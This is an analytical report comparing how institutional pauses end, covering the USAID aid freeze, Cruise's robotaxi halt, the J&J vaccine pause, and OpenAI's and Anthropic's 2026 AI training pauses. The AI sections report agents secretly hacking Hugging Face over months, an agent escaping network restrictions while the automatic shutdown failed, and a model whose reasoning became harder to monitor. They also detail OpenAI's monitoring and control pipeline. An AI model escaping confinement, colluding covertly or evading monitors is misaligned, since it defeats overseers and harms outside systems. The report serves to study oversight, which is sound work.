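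USAID did most of its work through contracts and grants to outside companies and charities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025) explains that the State Department extended the pause to most humanitarian and security aid, and that USAID told these partners to stop work except to wind down. Because the order covered payments as well as new commitments, many partners also stopped receiving money for work they had already done. A narrower order could have frozen new commitments while letting payments continue.

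In late January, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver for life-saving humanitarian aid. According to a partisan report by House Oversight Democrats, many partners reported trouble getting waivers, and those who succeeded often went unpaid. A waiver gave permission to work, but USAID staff still had to confirm that a project qualified and approve its invoices, and the agency had put many of those staff on leave. Contractors generally may not stop work because the government is late in paying them, so a waiver could oblige an organisation to resume work at its own expense.

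USAID's inspector general, Paul Martin, warned on 10 February that staff cuts and confusion about waivers had weakened oversight of $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. The White House fired him the next day. In March the Supreme Court refused to block a judge's order to pay for finished work, but payments were still late.

### What the review cancelled

Rubio announced the results of the review on 10 March, seven weeks into the 90-day pause. Counter (2025), in *US 'officially cancelling 83%' of USAID programs, Rubio says*, reported that the review had taken six weeks. ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete* reported that about 5,200 of 6,200 programs were cancelled, an average of more than 120 a day over those six weeks, including weekends. Rubio later testified that he had personally reviewed and terminated each award.

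The State Department had planned to settle its criteria in mid-February and then spend two months on a staged review. Instead it closed the review in late February and again in mid-March, while USAID's survey of its partners was still under way. Officials reportedly reopened the review in April and cut more programs.

The 83% figure overstates how much money the government withdrew because it gives small and large awards equal weight. By value, USAID had terminated $76.5 billion of its $159 billion in awards, or 48%, according to USAID OIG's *Terminated USAID Awards in Haiti*. Some of those awards had little money committed to them, and partners may already have spent the money in others. A 2026 study summarised in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* puts the actual loss of USAID funding at nearly 40%.

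Lewis reported for Reuters that well over 10,000 people lost their jobs. On 1 July 2025, USAID stopped running aid programs and the State Department took over the surviving awards. The State Department OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026) counted 1,504 surviving awards that September, with $51.5 billion committed and about $10 billion of that still to be paid out. The count had risen from 973 in June to 1,709 in August, partly because officials were still adding awards to the list.

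The department had trouble overseeing the awards it kept. Its Africa bureau received 232 of the 732 new positions it requested to manage 367 awards. Five of the 16 offices that answered the inspector general's questionnaire had never managed foreign aid before, and 113 awards had no office assigned to them. In May 2025 the inspector general had recommended that the department check whether it had enough staff and write a plan for the transfer. The department had not fully carried out those recommendations by July 2026, a year after taking over. It created a new under secretary for foreign assistance, but it had fewer experienced people checking the work than before the pause.

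### Did the aid pause fail?

The officials in charge regarded the pause as a success. Rubio called the cancellations an "overdue and historic reform" and wrote in July that an era of "government-sanctioned inefficiency" had ended, as The Daily Signal's *Rubio Rings the Death Knell of USAID* (2025) reported. Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency helped carry out the cuts, had boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper" on 3 February, five weeks before Rubio announced the results of the review.

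The pause failed as a review, since officials reached conclusions without waiting for their own survey and terminated some projects that they later reinstated. It did close the agency quickly. Senior officials probably wanted the closure, or at least had decided on it by early February, although many individual cancellations look more hasty than planned.

Whether the owner lost control depends on whether you count the president or Congress as the owner. The president's appointees controlled the money, the staff and the restart throughout. But Congress, which had appropriated the funds and directed some of them to particular purposes, lost much of its say over how the government used them. Miolene (2026), in *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of $19.2 Billion USAID Funds*, reported that USAID had told Congress it had up to $19.2 billion available for closing out awards, including $2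 billion for global health.

It is still unclear how much the government saved. When it ends an award for its own convenience, it must often reimburse costs such as severance pay and broken leases. During a downsizing in the 1990s, USAID concluded that its country offices needed closure decisions a year ahead to keep these costs down. Congress has asked GAO (2026) to calculate the savings and costs of both the pause and the terminations.

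### Estimates of deaths from the aid cuts

The most widely quoted estimate, 14 million additional deaths by 2030, comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* by Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2025). They compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 at different levels of USAID funding per person, adjusting for income, health spending, sanitation and other factors. Higher funding was associated with 15% lower mortality. They then simulated the effects of cutting funding by 83% in 2025 and possibly ending it from 2026.

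The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, used a simpler method. It estimated that $3,457 of health aid, or $17,837 of humanitarian and food aid, saves one life, and divided the fall in spending by those amounts. For example, health spending was $3.1 billion lower in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths.

| Estimate | Cut considered | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
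| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 83% of USAID funding in 2025, then a possible end to it | 14.1 million by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million) |
| *Lancet Global Health* study, 2026 | Aid from all donors falling by about 11% a year | 9.4 million by 2030 (range 6.2 to 12.6 million) |
| Center for Global Development, from spending | Actual fall in fiscal 2025 | 0.5 to 1.0 million in 2025 |
| Center for Global Development, from new commitments | Actual fall in fiscal 2025, if it continues | 0.67 to 1.6 million a year |
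| Brooke Nichols, Boston University | Elimination of USAID | About 780,000 in one year |

Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) makes the strongest criticism of the 14 million figure. The same statistical model implies that USAID prevented almost 92 million deaths in 21 years. If death rates at each age had stayed at their 2001 level, about 160 million more people would have died in that time, so USAID would account for 58% of the world's progress. Reason also argues that the model only correlates rising aid with falling mortality.

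That last criticism is partly unfair, because the researchers compared countries that received different amounts of aid and checked their results against deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. But their main model adjusted for a few periods of worldwide shock rather than for every year, so it could credit USAID with a general fall in mortality. *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a much weaker relationship in one version, though without all the original control variables.

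The cuts were also smaller than those modeled. Davide Rasella, who worked on both Lancet studies, told Devex that newer estimates put the reduction below 40% (*Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*). The 2026 study linked high levels of aid from all donors to a 23% fall in mortality. Since USAID provided only about a sixth of that aid, a 15% fall from the agency's aid alone seems too high. Countries that received a lot from USAID often received a lot from other donors too, so the first study's estimate for USAID may include the effect of their aid.

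The Center for Global Development's figures are easier to check, but they too could be far off. Choosing 2023 instead of 2024 as the baseline halves the estimate based on spending. The method also assumes that officials cut life-saving programs as deeply as others in the same account, and it leaves out any help from other donors and governments. The center describes such estimates as guesswork until someone collects data on the ground.

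Some of that help did arrive. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, although it may have lost about $500 million in American health aid. Rigby reported for Reuters in June 2026 that countries had filled gaps in HIV treatment and averted the worst case some had predicted. UNAIDS, in *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026), puts AIDS-related deaths in 2025 at 570,000 and says deaths and new infections are at their lowest in more than 30 years. But cuts hit prevention and testing hard, and people who catch HIV as a result may not fall ill for years.

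The estimate of 14 million deaths is therefore probably much too high, but hundreds of thousands of deaths in the first year is plausible. In Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID*, Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development similarly urged caution about precise numbers but expected people to die "in large numbers".

### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

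Cruise employees met officials the next day and tried to show them the full video, but connection problems interrupted it, and the employees did not mention the dragging. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a human driver ready to take over.

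Two days later, Cruise chose to stop driverless operations across the United States, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. In November it also stopped supervised driving on public roads and recalled 950 cars to correct the software that had caused the dragging. The repair took about five weeks, but by then the software was no longer the main obstacle to resuming operations.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash. The lawyers reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met state and federal regulators. They did not find that Cruise had set out to hide the dragging, but they criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

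Much of Cruise's leadership had gone by then. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive and a co-founder, resigned in November 2023. The company dismissed nine other executives in December and cut about 900 jobs, almost a quarter of its staff. It appointed a chief safety officer in February 2024 and a new chief executive that summer.

Cruise returned to the road slowly. In April 2024 it sent out human-driven cars in Phoenix, and in May it let the software drive under human supervision. It added Dallas and Houston, and in the autumn it planned to test up to five supervised cars in Silicon Valley. These steps resembled the staged restart at Los Alamos, but Cruise had no paying passengers and never resumed driverless service. State and federal authorities fined it a total of about $2.1 million, including $500,000 for submitting a false report about the crash.

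General Motors (GM) owned about 90% of Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it since 2016. On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, had kept running throughout Cruise's halt and by then provided more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

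GM might have ended Cruise's robotaxi program anyway. Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident or halt. But the pause left GM paying for a company with no revenue while Waymo won customers in the city where Cruise had been strongest. GM kept some of the technology and engineers for driver assistance in its own cars.

### The 11-day vaccine pause

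On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which was useful for people who were hard to reach twice because it needed only one dose. Six women aged 18 to 48, one of whom had died, had developed a rare blood clot in the brain along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses.

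Officials found the cases through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which had been collecting reports since 1990. They wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

The CDC already had an outside committee of vaccine experts, which met the next day but postponed a decision because it had too little information. By its second meeting, on 23 April, officials had confirmed 15 cases among almost eight million doses. All were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died. The rate was about seven cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and about one per million in older women.

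The committee compared this risk with that of COVID-19. The CDC estimated from a model that resuming vaccination for all adults would cause about 26 more clotting cases over six months and prevent roughly 600 to 1,400 deaths from the disease. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with one abstention. Some who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The agencies lifted the pause the same day and added a warning to the vaccine's information sheets.

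#### Effects on confidence and uptake

The share of Americans who considered this vaccine safe fell from 52% before the pause to 37% just after, according to YouGov polls. In a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% were confident in its safety after the pause, compared with 69% for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

The effect on vaccination as a whole is less clear. About a fifth of unvaccinated adults told KFF that the news had changed their minds in some way, but the share of all adults who had received a dose or wanted one as soon as possible was 61% in March and 64% in April. People's own accounts of why they changed their minds are weak evidence, and a loss among people who were still undecided could be hidden in the monthly totals.

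Daily vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million around the day the pause began and fell to about two million a month later. A decline was likely even without the pause because many of the people keenest to be vaccinated already had been, though some commentators blamed the pause. It began in every state at once, so there were no unaffected states for comparison.

The vaccine never became popular again. A Baltimore factory had also limited supply by contaminating millions of doses. In December 2021 the CDC recommended the other vaccines instead, and in May 2022, after 60 confirmed clotting cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted it to adults who could not or would not take those. The FDA withdrew the vaccine's authorisation in June 2023 at the company's request. These later decisions reflect well on the oversight system, because officials kept counting cases after the restart and acted again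 when the balance of risks changed. The vaccination campaign continued throughout because two other vaccines remained in use.

### How a halt becomes permanent

Contractors can run out of money before anyone decides whether to restart. USAID OIG's *Management Advisory* reports that the agency paid more than $8.9 million in interest on late bills in 2025. It attributes the delays to several causes, including staff shortages and a decision to process terminations before payments. Interest compensates companies that survive the wait, but it cannot revive bankrupt ones or bring back specialists who have left the field. The Congressional Research Service warned that such losses could leave the State Department without acceptable bidders for new projects, even if it wanted to resume work.

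Staff losses do similar damage inside the institution. Cruise cut almost a quarter of its workforce seven weeks after its national halt began, before the outside lawyers had reported. The cuts saved money and showed regulators that the company was serious, but managers had to choose whom to dismiss before they knew everything that needed repair. USAID lost staff who knew how to run kinds of awards that the State Department had never used.

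Cruise's restart was harder because regulators no longer trusted the company, and they needed its data to judge whether its cars were safe. Updating the software was not enough to reassure officials who believed that Cruise had withheld part of the story. During the vaccine pause, health officials disclosed their case numbers and their uncertainty. Confidence in the vaccine still fell, but doctors and regulators did not have to wonder whether the agencies were hiding cases, so restarting after 11 days was defensible.

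A funder can also leave while the program is still making progress. GM withdrew after Cruise had replaced its leaders and resumed supervised driving. The halt had raised the cost of reaching the market, and Waymo's growth had reduced what Cruise could expect to earn. Any company that pauses alone risks losing its funding in this way, even with a good safety plan, unless the funder has promised to pay for the delay.

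Money alone did not protect USAID. Congress cut only about $500 million of the $10 billion global health budget for fiscal 2025, according to the Center for Global Development, and most of the humanitarian budget survived. But from the day after the pause began until the end of September 2025, officials made only one new disaster relief award of more than $2 million. Existing awards expire, so officials can end a program without cancelling anything if they issue no new ones. Of the 1,485 surviving awards with a recorded end date, 1,022 had ended or were due to end by July 2026.

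A pause is most dangerous when a person who opposes the program decides alone whether it may resume. In the vaccine pause, outside experts discussed the evidence in public and voted on whether to resume. The aid order left that decision to the Secretary of State and officials who answered to the president, with no published threshold for resumption. A published restart condition, an outside vote and a rule that invoices must still be paid would protect a program from neglect and delay, but less so from leaders determined to close it. USAID's contractors, for example, won in court and still were not paid on time.

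## What did AI developers' own pauses in 2026 produce?

The AI developers that halted work in 2026 decided for themselves whether to restart, whereas health officials let a panel of outside experts vote on resuming use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, then stopped again in September after a model got past its internet restrictions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

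Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing software, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The company's staff also use the model internally, often before its public release. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using other tools. An agent can do damage during training or internal use, so a halt that covers only the model's release may come too late.

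### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. GovAI adds that such company policies later became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

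Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the new policy as giving the company more flexibility than binding it in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators intervened.

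The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. The policy provides for outside review of the risk reports. Anthropic also kept a narrower version of its promise to delay development, which applies only if Anthropic itself judges that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

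Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft. He told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic gave up the pledge just as the situation it was written for was arriving. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which applied when scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

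Anthropic's reason accurately describes the pressure on a single company. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses whenever rivals keep going. The episode also shows how easily a company can rewrite its own rules. By 8 July, the current version of the policy was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### OpenAI's halts in July and August

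OpenAI began with a narrow pause, halting access to one model trained for long-running tasks. Its staff had been making limited use of the model when they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that a persistent model has more chances to take an unwanted action. The company used the failures to write new tests.

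The same month, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had been working together for months without OpenAI's employees noticing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

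OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each research workload separately before letting it resume (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Los Alamos similarly restarted its work one activity at a time.

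A second problem arose in early August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, was Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates models as High or Critical in several areas. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra from strong test results on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

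OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* then required the company to act. It states that if a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

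On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. A significant number of other workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to new, more secure environments first.

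Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the pause as "pacing" and that its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to raise standards across the sector and prepare for similar models elsewhere. Fortune cautioned that it was hard to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate without the full technical account of the attack that OpenAI had promised.

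OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after setting higher safety and security requirements for it, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the cybersecurity finding. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying subscribers got it within days (The Next Web, 2026).

OpenAI claimed that Astra was its most aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to what people intended, and cited a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but some risk could remain. For example, a model that passes 100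 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. A test modelled on one incident also reveals little about other kinds of failure.

Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and Astra's was a less reliable guide to its behaviour. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in tests while becoming harder to monitor. The August halt had relied heavily on wider monitoring, so the new model weakened one of the safeguards OpenAI had just expanded.

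### The second incident

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, an agent in a training run got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was supposed to work offline with a stored copy of the web. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

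Under OpenAI's own rules, staff should have ended the run much sooner. Since August, its safety, security and research teams had been expected to pause any activity that caused a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers such an alert. This incident presumably should have qualified, in which case staff should have stopped the run about 45 minutes after the breach. It continued for roughly two hours after that.

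OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that before restarting, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and do more "red-teaming", or simulated attacks, on the system. This halt was broader than the one in August, and its restart condition was easier to test.

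OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It had barred internet access and directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

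The September incident is strong evidence that OpenAI restarted too early in August. The company had used the summer halt to strengthen isolation and network controls, but a gap in the network controls let the agent out. When OpenAI argued that the training was safe, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The CDC had a similar experience with its Ebola laboratory in 2014.

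The incident also shows some improvement in monitoring. Before the Hugging Face attack, agents had cooperated for months without anyone at OpenAI knowing, but in September the monitors detected the breach in 15 minutes. Better monitoring will also reveal incidents that would once have gone unnoticed, so a rising count does not necessarily mean that the models are becoming more dangerous. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

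In September the alarm worked, but the off switch failed. To keep control of a paused program, an institution must be able to stop it when it decides to, and two weeks of preparation had not established that OpenAI could. The simplest way to find out would have been a drill in which staff triggered a false alarm during a harmless run and timed the shutdown.

### One model withheld, another released

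On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. BNN Bloomberg attributed the decision to concerns about the model "going rogue". The same day, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

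A safety case, used by operators of nuclear plants and aircraft, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI called safety cases of that quality an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It offered a first set of guidelines instead. If the guidelines were applied to every run, the condition for restarting after a single halt would become a permanent requirement.

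OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after withholding Astra's predecessor. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes them mainly as better and more efficient tools for professional work. The safety evidence is in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's tests of biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, its analysis of possible threats, its safeguards and its internal use of the models.

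Both models rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that Astra also rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI had stopped work in August over a possible Critical cyber rating, but by November it was selling two models with that rating. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards for models that reach the threshold but does not ban them. Release therefore depends on whether OpenAI's leaders judge the safeguards to be good enough.

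Outside testers contributed some of the evidence. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. An early variant of Astra, tested without the separate filters that screen its conversations, rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks meant to stop misuse of biology. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests throughout, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

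This is how outside testing should work, and it took 18 days for one area of risk. But SecureBio examined misuse by people, whereas the concern about GPT-6.1 was how the model itself might behave. Capability ratings cannot resolve that concern either, because a model's capability does not determine whether it stays within its limits. The tests of GPT-6.2's own behavior matter more here, and OpenAI designed and ran the main ones itself.

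### What OpenAI changed

The most substantial change was to monitoring. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors all tool use.

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or part of a word.
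2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's finding concerning activity.
4. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot clear the activity within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause it.

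The last step rightly stops the work unless somebody can justify continuing it, as in a Nunn-McCurdy breach. But even if everyone meets the time targets, a dangerous run could continue for an hour, which is a long time for software that acts in seconds.

The table sets the main changes beside what is known about how they have performed.

| Change | Announced | Performance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring of models that use tools | 18 August | Flagged the September breach within 15 minutes |
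| Staff pause activity they cannot clear in 30 minutes | 18 August | The September run continued for two and a half hours after the alert |
| Stronger isolation of research systems | 18 August | An agent found a gap on 20 September, and OpenAI rebuilt the controls before restarting |
| Safety documentation before each frontier training run | 28 September | OpenAI had published guidelines and was still writing the full framework |
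| Offline training, with an automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | 18 November | OpenAI's own agents attacked the restricted environments before the October restart |
| Research work stops within 35 seconds of an order | 18 November | OpenAI's figure |

The last two rows address the September failure directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the current safeguards for research, internal use and public release, along with a process for disclosing incidents. The 35-second figure comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the mechanism works reliably, 35 seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours.

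Outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review earlier in the year. As of October, they had not verified the company's fixes.

OpenAI also promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover these safeguards during both training and release. The September guidelines and the November description of safeguards contain parts of such a policy, but neither is the promised revision, and in November the company was still rating its models on the High and Critical scale. The delay matters because the framework sets out who makes the decisions, and because a rule is easier to drop quietly if it appears only in a blog post.

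### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains the company's reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

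News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage of Amodei's essay that refers only to pretraining. Pretraining is an earlier and more useful stage to pause, because a company cannot lose control of a model it has not yet trained or have that model stolen.

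Anthropic also transferred staff alongside the delay. It had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because the six-week halt ends in January, while staff who stay in their new posts will still be checking models long afterwards. The Navy and Los Alamos both resumed work without solving their staffing problems.

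Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build its successors. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replied that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately helping to build the next generation.

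A 14-day wait will not slow progress much. If a company took 90 days to build each generation, the wait would add at most about 16% to that time, and probably less, because older models could keep helping in the meantime. The wait would be useful mainly for testing. But SecureBio needed 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks alone, so the wait could end before an outside tester finished a comparable assessment.

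Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access like an employee's. Amodei had called for them earlier in the autumn, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September, advocated similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators could have noticed that OpenAI's agents were secretly cooperating, or asked whether anyone had tested the automatic shutdown. Testers who see only a finished model a few weeks before its release are unlikely to learn such things.

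#### Was the delay a real sacrifice?

Amodei says the delay was precautionary and did not follow any safety or security incident. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

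Amodei still opposes pausing all AI development, calling such a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that a careful leading company can get others to adopt better practices, because recruits and customers will ask for them. By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay is partly an example for its competitors to follow.

Critics doubt that this works. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that even the best practices it offers are "woefully inadequate". Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before the announcement, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. On the day its shares were first sold, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on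 work towards self-improving AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Anthropic gave up. They cannot tell whether it would otherwise have been ready to begin pretraining in November, and the computers reserved for that work can presumably be used for something else until January. The staff transfers are stronger evidence of a real sacrifice, because experienced researchers are scarce and Anthropic took them from the teams that improve its products.

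Nothing compelled Anthropic to delay. In February it had abandoned a rule that would have required a pause under stated conditions, on the grounds that acting alone made little sense, yet nine months later it acted alone. A voluntary delay is better than none, but the company can end it whenever it chooses. OpenAI's August halt had a firmer basis, because the Preparedness Framework had set out in advance what a Critical finding would require.

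### Who could refuse a restart?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed outside approval to restart, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's agreement to return the 737 MAX to service. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's leaders will likewise decide in January whether their own progress is satisfactory.

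| Halt | What stopped | What had to happen before a restart | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | OpenAI checked each workload | Varied by workload |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | OpenAI strengthened its systems and monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI set higher safety and security requirements | Longer than two weeks |
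| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | OpenAI confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic must be satisfied with security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The companies know their own systems best, and an outside body with a veto would have needed expert staff who could check a repair within days. OpenAI's September halt was short partly because the company could use its own agents to find flaws. An agency that took months to decide could have turned an 11-day halt into something like the gain-of-function funding pause, which lasted more than three years.

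But the second incident shows the risk of letting a company judge its own work. In August OpenAI chose the requirements, decided it had met them and restarted the run while it had a valuable model waiting for release. An outside reviewer might also have missed the network gap, but it would have had no product to launch and could have asked to see the shutdown system work.

Outside testers have influence but not this kind of power. If OpenAI had refused to fix the weakness that SecureBio found, SecureBio could only have complained publicly. The same limit applies to Anthropic's embedded evaluators unless a manager, a board or a regulator has to act on their reports.

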